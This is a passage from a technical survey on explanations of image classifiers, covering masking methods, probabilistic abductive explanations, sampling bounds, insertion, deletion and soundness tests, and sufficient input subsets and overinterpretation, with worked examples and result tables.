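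A mask optimised for one k can give a poor ranking at other sizes. One of their variants therefore averages the masks for several values of k, and another optimises the whole ranking at once. Both did better than standard RDE and the other methods in the ordering test. The second optimises a matrix with one row and one column per pixel, which already means about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit. They do not consider a direct implementation feasible for large images.

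In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) replace assumed density filtering with sampling. They draw random fills, average the distortion over them and follow the gradient. The model must be differentiable, but its layers need not be known. The method allows any measure of distortion. With −log p(y) as the measure, the expected distortion becomes the abductive robustness loss of Suhail, Anand and Sethi.

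Kolek and colleagues also apply masks to other representations of a signal, such as the frequencies in a recording. In earlier work, researchers used such a mask to test whether an instrument classifier relied more on the magnitude or the phase of the sound.

The two groups disagree about the fills. Kolek and colleagues object that noise produces images unlike anything in the training data, so an explanation may depend on how the network behaves on inputs it wasn't trained to handle. They suggest using a generative network to produce the fills. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta keep Gaussian noise because fills that adapt more closely to the data can hide the classifier's reasoning. For instance, a generator given a dog's collar might draw the dog back in, which would make the collar look sufficient even if the classifier ignored collars.

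### When keeping another pixel lowers the probability

As the first section showed, a larger explanation can be less likely to keep the label. For example, the classifier f = x1 OR x2 labels the input (1,0) as 1. Keeping neither pixel preserves the label with probability 3/4, but keeping x2 at 0 lowers this to 1/2. The value x2 = 0 is evidence against the label, and randomising x2 can change it to 1, which is evidence for the label.

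This lack of monotonicity undermines the single pass of the deletion algorithm from the section on logical solvers. Suppose we require δ = 0.7 in the example and start with both pixels kept:

1. Freeing pixel 1 leaves {2}, with probability 1/2, so the algorithm keeps pixel 1.
2. Freeing pixel 2 leaves {1}, with probability 1, so the algorithm frees pixel 2.

The search returns {1}, although the empty set also qualifies, with probability 3/4. A single pass over the pixels is enough under the strict definition, but here pixel 1 was needed only while the search kept pixel 2.

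Going through the pixels again until no single pixel can be removed would solve this case, but not every case. Suppose an image has two pixels with three possible grey levels each, both are mid-grey, and the classifier outputs 1 if both or neither of them are mid-grey. Keeping one pixel preserves the output with probability 1/3, because the other must also come out mid-grey. Keeping neither preserves it with probability 5/9. For δ = 1/2, we cannot drop either pixel alone, but we can drop both together. In general, to be certain that a set is subset-minimal, we have to consider all its subsets.

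Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for decision trees, finding a subset-minimal explanation takes polynomial time under the strict definition but is NP-hard under the probabilistic one.

They also prove that monotonicity returns if one averages the probability over all inputs instead of explaining a single one, so the deletion algorithm works again. For f = x1 OR x2 with uniform inputs, two random inputs get the same label with probability 0.625. If they must agree on x2, this rises to 0.75, even though keeping x2 lowers the probability for the input (1,0). But the result is a single set of features shared by all inputs, which is of little use for photographs, where the object can be anywhere in the frame.

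### Probabilistic abductive explanations

The usual response is to settle for a locally minimal set, where removing any single feature makes the probability fall below δ. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* shows that this is practical for several simple kinds of classifier. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf covers a block of inputs, and multiplying the number of values allowed for each feature gives the block's size. Adding up the sizes of the blocks with the predicted label and dividing by the total size of all blocks gives the exact probability without sampling.

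In one example, a tree has three features, and the strict explanation needs features 1 and 3. Fixing feature 3 alone leaves 16 possible inputs, 15 of which get the same label, so the probability of keeping the label is 15/16, or about 94%. A user who accepts 93% therefore gets a shorter explanation.

In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) extend the approach to random forests and to neural networks whose weights and hidden outputs are −1 or 1. They estimate the probability either from random samples or with a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula. The search starts from a strict explanation and frees features one at a time. The algorithms in both papers make only one pass, so they can stop too early, as in the OR example.

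Stopping early seems to matter little for decision trees. Izza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 99.8% of the explanations were subset-minimal. The order of the features can still affect an explanation's size. In their small example with a threshold of 0.7, one order gives {1,2}, although feature 3 alone would be enough.

The table gives some of their averages. The threshold is 0.95 for the random forests and 0.99 for the neural networks, which tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images.

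| Classifier and data | Strict explanation: features | Probabilistic explanation: features | Time for the probabilistic one (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, German credit (21 features) | 12.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Forest, ionosphere (34 features) | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Forest, parity (10 features) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Network, digits 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 |
| Network, digits 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 |

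Much of the size of the strict explanations evidently comes from ruling out a small share of unusual inputs. Parity is an exception. It depends on whether a count is odd or even, so freeing a single relevant feature makes both answers equally likely. Allowing a small share of inputs to change the answer therefore doesn't make the explanation smaller.

For the digits, the smaller explanation takes far longer to find. The strict one took about half a second, while for 0 and 8 the probabilistic search failed to finish within ten minutes on 11 of 100 images. The 99% probability is also calculated as if every black-and-white pattern were equally likely, so it applies to backgrounds of random static rather than handwriting.

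### Weights instead of a yes-or-no choice

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran instead fix the size k and look for the explanation with the lowest relevance error, which for a classifier is the probability that the label changes. They also let an explanation give each feature a weight, so that it can cover models that output a number. In one example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11, which a list of the two features would not show.

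An explanation is a weight vector w with at most k non-zero entries and w·x = f(x). Its relevance error is the average loss between f(z) and f(x) over random inputs z with w·z = w·x. Here z may differ from x even in the features with non-zero weights, as long as the weighted differences sum to zero, so these features do not form a sufficient set in the usual sense. Minimising the relevance error is again NP^PP-hard for neural networks.

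Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the average loss between w·z and f(z) over all random inputs. This is an ordinary regression problem. Their features are binary, and each one differs from x independently with a probability that shrinks as a parameter σ grows. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

The factor comes from restricting the average to inputs z with the same weighted sum as x. For these inputs, w·z equals f(x), so the two kinds of loss are the same. The average loss over them is at most the average over all inputs divided by the probability of drawing such an input. This probability is at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, the chance that all k weighted features keep their values.

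The bound is useful mainly for small changes. With uniform fills (σ = 0) and k = 5, the factor is 32. With σ = 3 it is only 1.28, but each feature then has only a 4.7% chance of changing. In a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, about 37 would change on average, so most of the background would remain. In experiments with different values of k and σ, the method had a lower relevance error than LIME, a standard method that fits a linear model around one prediction.

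### What a number of random fills can show

Outside simple classifiers, the probability of keeping the label usually has to come from samples. Suppose a set of kept pixels passes n independent random fills without a single change of label. If p is the true probability of a change, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

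p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Macdonald and colleagues drew 64 fills per photograph, which gives a p of 4.6%. They used the fills to estimate distortion, not to count changed labels, but even if no fill had changed the label, a failure rate of one background in 22 would still have been possible.

An example is an eleven-pixel version of the earlier classifier, x1 AND (x2 OR … OR x11), on an all-white image. If we keep only pixel 1, just one of the 1,024 possible backgrounds, the all-black one, changes the label. The table shows how likely such a set is to pass.

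| Random fills, no label changed | Failure rate at most (95% confidence) | Chance that a set failing on 1 in 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 94% |
| 512 | 0.58% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 38% |
| 3,100 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

The bound never reaches zero, so sampling can refute strict sufficiency but never establish it.

The calculation is also valid only if the search did not use the same fills to choose the mask. Testing many masks can mislead too, because a mask with a 5% failure rate has a 3.8% chance of passing all 64 fills. Among 100 such masks, about four will pass them all.

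This problem arises at every pixel in the deletion algorithm, because each decision to free a pixel relies on a separate estimate. Izza and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error probability by the number of features. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. For 95% confidence that all 784 estimates for an MNIST image are within 0.01, each estimate needs about 51,800 samples, or about 41 million classifier runs in total.

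## Random photographs as backgrounds, and testing explanations of wrong labels

Random noise almost never forms a second object, so a mask that passes a noise test may still fail when another object appears beside the kept pixels. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) fills the background with random photographs instead. It also checks whether a method can produce an equally convincing explanation for a label the classifier rejected. If the method can, its explanation of the predicted label is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

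### Insertion, deletion and the scores for text

Their check builds on two common tests of a saliency map. Insertion starts from an empty image, usually plain grey, and restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them. The insertion score is the classifier's average score for the label during this process (the area under the curve). Deletion starts from the original image and replaces the top-ranked pixels first, so a good map has a low deletion score.

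The four-pixel classifier x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4) outputs 1 on the input 1111. With black (0) as the fill, a map that ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 gives outputs of 0, 1, 1, 1 during insertion, which average 3/4. A map that ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which average 1/4. During deletion, the first ranking gives 0 at every step, and the second gives 1, 1, 0, 0.

Each insertion step tests sufficiency with one fixed fill, but it records the score and not just the label. A high insertion score therefore shows that small sets of top-ranked pixels are enough on a grey background, but not that they are enough on other backgrounds. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary. The names can mislead, because deleting the least relevant pixels first is equivalent to inserting the most relevant ones first, as an overview of evaluation metrics by the German Research Center for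 Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) points out.

For text classifiers, researchers use two related scores. If r is the set of words in the explanation and y the predicted label, then

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r).

Suppose a film review gets a score of 0.90 for "positive", its three highlighted words alone get 0.85, and the review without them gets 0.40. The sufficiency score is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and the comprehensiveness score is 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40). Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good. When the highlighted words are scored alone, the other words are removed and nothing fills their place.

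All these tests use the classifier's score, which can change a lot without changing the label. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adds or removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted label changes. This test is closer to the abductive requirement, which is about the label.

### How a mask can justify a rejected label

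When the background is plain grey, the label may depend on the outline of the mask as well as the kept pixels, because the outline is also visible. For example, a plain white image contains no digit. But if a mask keeps the pixels in the shape of a 3 and the rest are filled with black, the composite shows a white 3 on a black background, and a digit classifier will probably label it "3". The kept pixels are all the same, so the digit comes entirely from the shape of the mask.

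*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a composite image x̃, a mask M and a label C,

I(x̃; C) = I(x̃; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x̃).

The first term on the right is the information in the pixel content once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the composite is known. With a constant fill, the composite usually reveals the mask, so the third term is close to zero and nearly all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

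Gupta and colleagues found large effects of this kind on CIFAR-10. A network gave one image a score of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog", but a mask they optimised for "frog" had an insertion score of 0.71. On a photograph of a ship, a mask for "cat" had a score of 0.18. They used a total variation penalty for both masks, so smoothing the outline does not fully solve the problem.

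A mask can also justify a rejected label by hiding the evidence against it. The four-pixel classifier outputs 0 on the input 1000, but if we keep pixel 1 and fill the others at random, it outputs 1 in seven of eight cases. Pixel 1 therefore seems to explain the output 1.

Strict abductive explanations cannot fail in this way. The original background is one of the allowed fills, and the classifier gives its original label with it, so no part of the image can force a different label. Tests with grey, noise or photographs almost never include the original background, so they lack this guarantee.

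### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues apply both terms to saliency methods. The statement to prove is that the classifier gives image x the label a, and its degree of truth is the score p(a | x). The saliency map for a serves as the proof. Its strength g(a) is its insertion score for a, with grey fill. For numbers α and β of at most 1, the method is

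α-complete if g(a) ≥ α · p(a | x), and

β-sound if g(a) ≤ p(a | x) / β.

If both numbers are close to 1, the map's insertion score stays close to the classifier's own score. To measure this, they compute for each label

completeness = min { max(g(a), ε₁) / p(a | x), 1 }

soundness = min { max(p(a | x), ε₂) / g(a), 1 }.

They take the worst label for each image and average over the images. The thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with tiny scores. On Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.001. The choice of ε₂ greatly affects the soundness of masks for rejected labels. For example, the soundness of the "frog" mask is 0.0014 with ε₂ = 0.001, but 0.14 with ε₂ = 0.1, the value they use for CIFAR-10.

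Their main example is a photograph with a score of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compare two versions of their own method with masks produced by the network that Phang, Park and Geras (2020) train in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*. In the table, they consider only these two labels and set both thresholds to zero.

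| Masks | Insertion, "desk" | Insertion, "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, stronger total variation penalty | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gupta and colleagues, weaker penalty | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

The weaker penalty has the best insertion result for the predicted label, but its mask for "desktop computer" gets more than twice the score that the classifier gave this label on the full photograph, and soundness drops to 0.44.

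Soundness also penalises an inflated score for the predicted label. In Suhail and colleagues' charger photograph, masking raised the score for "radio" from 0.28 to 0.91. If we use the score on the masked image in place of the insertion score, the soundness is 0.28 / 0.91, or 0.31. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) likewise warn that methods that compute a map for a chosen class can make that class appear more likely than it is. They prefer explanations that keep the scores of all labels close to their original values. The KL term in Suhail and colleagues' loss serves the same purpose.

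### Optimising a mask on random photographs

For an image x and any label a, Gupta and colleagues look for a mask M that minimises

E[−log p(a | x̃)] + λ_TV · TV(M) + λ₁ · ‖M‖₁,

where x̃ is the composite image, its fill r is a random photograph from the training set, and TV is the total variation. If a is the predicted label and Gaussian noise replaces the photographs, the first term is the abductive robustness loss. The method has no activation matching and no separate network to produce the mask.

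The optimisation runs as follows:

1. Start with a coarse mask, for example 56 by 56 values, each kept between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid function.
2. Enlarge it to the 224 by 224 pixels of the image by interpolation.
3. Draw ten photographs and place the kept pixels on top of each.
4. Average the loss over the ten composites, add the two penalties and adjust the mask by gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 2,000 steps in total.

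Each mask thus has to work on about 20,000 composites. Many of the photographs show an object of another class, so the kept pixels have to outweigh it. If a mask keeps only a patch of fur, the classifier might answer "dog" when the patch is on a grey background but not when a cat appears beside it.

As with the robustness loss, the requirement is an average, so some photographs can change the label even when the value is low. The photographs come from the training collection and are chosen without regard to the kept pixels. If they come from Imagenette's own ten classes, roughly one in ten already shows an object of the class that the mask is supposed to justify, which makes the test slightly easier.

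Using random photographs as backgrounds does not remove the signal from the mask's shape either. A 3-shaped piece of a blank white page would often still be legible as a 3 on top of a street scene.

### Results on Imagenette

Gupta and colleagues tested the masks on 1,000 images with a ResNet-50 classifier. By default, they enlarge the coarse mask by a factor of four and set λ_TV to 0.01. The other versions of their method in the table each change one setting.

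| Method | Insertion | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, default | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grey fill during optimisation | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No upsampling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| λ_TV = 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random ranking of pixels | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Upsampling and total variation greatly improve soundness and reduce completeness only slightly. Researchers had usually justified both by the more natural look of the resulting masks. Removing either one raises the insertion score, so judging by that score alone would favour dropping them. Soundness should be judged alongside completeness, because a method that justifies no label well can hardly justify a wrong one. Random ranking is such a method, and here it has better soundness than the version without upsampling.

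All the figures in the table come from insertion with grey fill, so masks optimised on photographs scored better on grey than masks optimised on grey. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to photographs making the task harder. Another possible reason is that insertion averages over every number of kept pixels. If a few pixels are enough on grey, the area penalty may push the rest of the mask towards zero, leaving little basis for ranking those pixels. The result shows that optimising on photographs produces better rankings for this test, but not how often a finished mask keeps the label when the background is a new photograph.

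Further experiments also used photographs as the fill during evaluation. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These scores are based on only the two most probable labels and use different thresholds, so they are not comparable with the Imagenette figures.

| λ_TV | Completeness, grey | Completeness, photographs | Soundness, grey | Soundness, photographs |
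|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Any label, right or wrong, is harder to justify on photograph backgrounds than on grey, so completeness falls and soundness rises. The difference is largest without a total variation penalty. Insertion on grey therefore overstates how well these masks preserve the label, especially when they are fragmented. The penalty helps with both backgrounds.

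### Why total variation improves soundness

Gupta and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier that predicts +1 if Σ w_i x_i is positive and −1 otherwise. A mask keeps a set S of coordinates and sets the rest to zero, so it justifies +1 if the sum over S is positive and −1 if that sum is negative. Without further restrictions, a mask can justify −1 even when the full sum is positive, by keeping only coordinates where w_i x_i is negative.

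If the coordinates are shuffled at random and S must be an unbroken interval, which limits its total variation to 2, a mask can no longer pick out the negative contributions one by one. A long interval contains positive and negative contributions in roughly the same proportions as the whole input, so the sum almost always has the right sign.

For example, let 6,000 of 10,000 coordinates contribute +1 and the rest −1. If we could choose any coordinates, we could reach a total of −4,000. An interval of 1,000 coordinates has an expected total of 200, and by Hoeffding's inequality its total is zero or less with probability at most e⁻²⁰. There are 9,001 such intervals, so the chance that any of them justifies −1 is below 1 in 50,000.

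The interval also has to be long enough. In the same example, an interval of five coordinates has a negative total about 32% of the time, so short intervals that justify the wrong label are easy to find. Gupta and colleagues' theorem requires a length proportional to log(d)/γ², where d is the number of coordinates and γ is the margin, the smallest distance from the decision boundary. The area penalty, however, favors short intervals because it rewards small masks.

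The example covers only one of the two ways to justify a rejected label. Coordinates set to zero add nothing to the sum, so the shape of the mask carries no signal in the example. For images, where the mask's shape can carry a signal, a total variation penalty should also reduce it, because a shorter outline can form fewer shapes.

Photographs also differ from shuffled coordinates because evidence for another label is often concentrated in one region. Gupta and colleagues show images of elephants and zebras together for which the classifier strongly favours one label. Their method finds a separate, sensible mask for each animal. A compact mask around the zebra may get a high score for "zebra" although the full image got a low one. The mask then counts as unsound, even though it correctly shows that the classifier can recognise the zebra. They leave open how to extend soundness to images with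 several valid labels.

### Using one mask for every label

A method can score well on soundness without searching for evidence for the wrong labels. Phang and colleagues give their mask network the image but no label, so it returns the same mask for every label. A mask around a dog gives little support to "church", so the method gets a high soundness score for "church".

Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they note it can be unintentional. Phang and colleagues had a practical reason, since users often want an explanation when the correct label is unknown. They trained the masker used in this comparison against a changing pool of classifiers, and they acknowledge that such a masker may be inadequate for interpreting a particular classifier.

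When Gupta and colleagues altered their own method to return the predicted label's mask for every label, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall, because any label with a score below ε₁ automatically gets a completeness of 1. To detect this trick, they also measure the worst completeness among the labels other than the predicted one, using only images whose second most probable label has a score of at least 0.01. The masks of Phang and colleagues and the altered method both do badly on this measure.

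*What You See is What You Classify* (2022) trains one network that outputs a mask for every class at once, which avoids a separate optimisation for each label. Suhail and colleagues report masks only for the predicted label, so the soundness of their method is unknown. One could test it by replacing the predicted label with a rejected one in the two cross-entropy terms and removing the terms that compare the explanation with the original activations and scores.

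### Evaluation work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that the fill strongly affects these tests. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that their ranking under deletion changed with the fill. Rankings under insertion were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from composites unlike the training images.

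The choice of perturbation affects which pixels matter most, even for a linear classifier. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by w_i x_i, while adding noise ξ to it changes the score by w_i ξ. Suppose two pixels have values 1 and 3 and weights 2 and 1. Setting them to zero lowers the score by 2 for the first and 3 for the second, so the second matters more. If the same noise is added to each, the first matters more because its weight is larger. A saliency method that ranks pixels by weight times value therefore suits setting pixels to zero, while one that ranks them by weight suits adding noise.

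Picard and colleagues also ran classifiers on images of only fill and often got confident predictions. If a plain grey image already receives a high score for some label, every mask for that label starts with a high insertion score, which makes insertion less sound for a reason unrelated to the kept pixels. They propose using as fill an image optimised so that the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer are zero. A random photograph can also favour a label, but using a new one for each draw should at least avoid favouring the same label every time.

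Generated backgrounds can also distort deletion. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, a generative model may replace the snow with more snow, so removing the original snow seems to have no effect.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices and propose a checklist for reporting them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, instead retrain or fine-tune the classifier on images that keep only the top-ranked features.

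The fill also affects the search for a mask. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, which optimises a mask without using any other photographs. It fills the background with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a heavily distorted one. The distorted copy initially has a weight of at most 0.25, so most of the background is the blurred original, which may supply part of the evidence for the label. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their masks are sufficient only with this fill.

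The evaluation of SEAMS also included ROAD, the test from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, because a constant fill can produce images unlike the training data. ROAD estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the outline of the mask harder to see than a constant fill does. With this fill, which the optimisation did not use, and the top 10% of pixels kept, SEAMS preserved an average score of 74% for the target label on one vision transformer, compared with 56% for the next-best method.

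Running the optimisation for only 50 steps raised the ROAD score to almost 80%. Longer optimisation may fit the mask too closely to its own fill. Tracking the score on random photographs during the optimisation could test this.

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from a vision transformer and a convolutional network. The two networks' masks had an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of only about 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on the same network when the target was the class score. They infer that the two networks rely on different parts of the image, but masks that exploit each network's quirks would also overlap more within a network than between networks. Optimising masks for rejected labels would help distinguish these explanations, because quirks that can produce any label would result in low soundness.

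## Sufficient pixel sets that people cannot read, and images the network never saw

The total variation penalty keeps masks compact, so they usually show something recognisable. Without such a penalty, a search can return scattered pixels that look like static but that the network still gives the original label with near certainty. These pixels are sufficient when the rest of the image is filled in as it was during the search. It is less clear whether they show what the network relies on in ordinary photographs, or only how it responds to images unlike its training data.

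### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset (SIS) as a minimal set S of features with

f(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f is the classifier's score for the label in question and τ is a threshold, such as 0.7 for the paper's MNIST digits. The composite x_S keeps the pixels in S and sets every other pixel to its average value over the dataset. The test uses only this one fixed fill, but it requires the score to reach τ. When τ is high, keeping the same label is not enough to pass.

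The search works backwards from the full image:

1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
2. Start from the fully masked image and restore the pixels in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored pixels form an SIS.
3. Mask this SIS permanently and search the remaining pixels for another one. Stop when they score below τ.

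The four-pixel classifier x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4) outputs 1 on the input 1111. With black as the fill and τ = 0.5, the search can mask pixels 2 and 3 without lowering the score. Masking either remaining pixel then brings the score to 0, so which one is masked first depends on how the program breaks ties. If the search masks pixel 1 before pixel 4, it later restores pixel 4, then pixel 1, and returns {1,4}. Pixels 2 and 3 alone score 0, so the search ends with a single SIS, although {1,2} and {1,3} would also have qualified. The SISs of one image never overlap, so they list separate pieces of evidence and not every possible explanation.

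The first step continues after the score falls below τ because the score can recover when fewer pixels remain. As with the probabilistic explanations described earlier, the result is only locally minimal. If the fully masked image's score already reaches τ, the method returns nothing.

In one experiment, Carter and colleagues explained networks that predict whether a protein binds to a DNA sequence, using 422 datasets. Biologists already know the short patterns that many of these proteins bind to, which provided an independent check on the explanations. The SISs matched these patterns more closely than other methods' explanations did. This is good evidence that backward selection can find meaningful features, at least in short sequences built from only four letters.

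### Confident labels for a few dozen pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. With τ = 0.99, the average SIS covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels. The paper uses "overinterpretation" to mean that a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in regions without meaningful content.

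Full backward selection would take about four billion classifier runs for one ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. A faster version ranks the pixels by the gradient of the score with respect to the mask and removes 100 at a time, which takes about 900 gradient computations. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. With τ = 0.9, the sets for Inception v3 contained 9.1% of the image on average.

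They then kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and 10% in each ImageNet image, and set the rest to zero, the average value after normalisation. The table compares keeping the highest-ranked pixels with keeping the same number of random ones. For the last two columns, they trained and tested new networks on such sparse images.

| Network, data | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels | Retrained, selected | Retrained, random |
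|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the original networks were as accurate on the selected 5% of pixels as on full images, and slightly more confident. Four people shown 100 such images named the right class for 19% of them, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40% when 30% of the pixels were visible and 68% when half were.

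Some of the ImageNet sets lay mostly outside the object. The set for a pizza covered the edge of the plate and the table, and the set for a traffic light covered the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpreted as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the gradient-based search also tended to select border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the original search produced a different pattern for the same networks. ResNet20's pixels clustered at the bottom border only because of how the program broke ties. The location of the border pixels therefore partly reflects the search method, although the pixels are still sufficient for the prediction.

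SIS size also depends on a network's overall confidence. Recalibrating ResNet18 so that its scores better matched its accuracy increased the average SIS from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16, the average rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached a score of 0.99.

These figures describe convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2016. Vision transformers have since become common, and Carter and colleagues show example SISs from one with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The examples suggest that it overinterprets too, but Carter and colleagues do not report its average SIS size or its accuracy on sparse images. More recently, the SEAMS masks from the previous section preserved most of a vision transformer's score with 10% of the pixels, though the removed pixels were filled differently.

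### Do the networks rely on these pixels?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the sparse pixels are real statistical patterns in the datasets and that networks learn to use them. Alternatively, a mostly grey image may be so far from the training data that we can infer little about the network's original prediction from its answer on that image.

They argued that the patterns were real mainly because a new network trained on the selected pixels could learn the labels, even when its architecture differed from that of the network used to select them. If the pixels were only a quirk of one network, a new network should not be able to do this. But comparing its accuracy with the accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images raises a doubt about this argument.

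| Pixels selected with | New network | Accuracy on selected pixels | Same architecture on full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

ResNet20 was more accurate on 5% of the pixels than on whole photographs, provided ResNet18 had chosen the pixels. Its advantage was larger on a corrupted version of the test images, at 75.1% against 69.4%. Accuracy is generally close to that of the network that selected the pixels, whichever network is then trained on them. The most likely reason is that the selection passes on the selecting network's prediction, since the search picks pixels that support the predicted label and the mask's shape can also carry a signal. Using the predicted label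 avoids leaking the true label directly, but the two agree for about 95% of the images. Training a network on the masks alone, without pixel colours, could test for this leak.

Retraining on random pixels has no such leak. On ImageNet, Inception v3 retrained on a random tenth of each image's pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, only seven percentage points less than with selected pixels. Sparse pixels evidently contain a lot of information about the label, but this does not show that the original network used it.

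Another test is whether other networks can classify the same pixel subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them, and ResNet20 and VGG16 did little better. Carter and colleagues infer that each network relies on different patterns. The result fits equally well with a search that exploits chance quirks in one network's response to sparse images. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels, so a search has many chances to find such quirks.

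Misclassified images had smaller SISs on average than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. This link between SIS size and behaviour on full images is harder to explain as a mere reaction to grey backgrounds. However, an average difference cannot show that a particular set of pixels caused a particular prediction.

Applying Gupta and colleagues' soundness test, by searching for 5% subsets that support a rejected label, would be more informative. One could also replace the zeros with random photographs and count how many of the 5% subsets keep their label.

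### Distribution shift

Kolek and colleagues object that noise produces images unlike the training data, an example of distribution shift. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, raise this objection to constant background colours as well.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information about the label, but the original network could not use it.

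Distribution shift can also make a sufficient object look insufficient. In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), greying out part of a freight car lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out patches of the background while leaving the car visible lowered the score to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this larger drop to the unnatural grey patches, rather than to the background mattering more than the car, because the score fell much less when they filled the same patches with realistic content.

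The objection applies when we use a network's behavior on composites to infer what it used in the original photograph. It does not affect the strict definition of an abductive explanation, which covers unusual backgrounds too.

### Five fills compared

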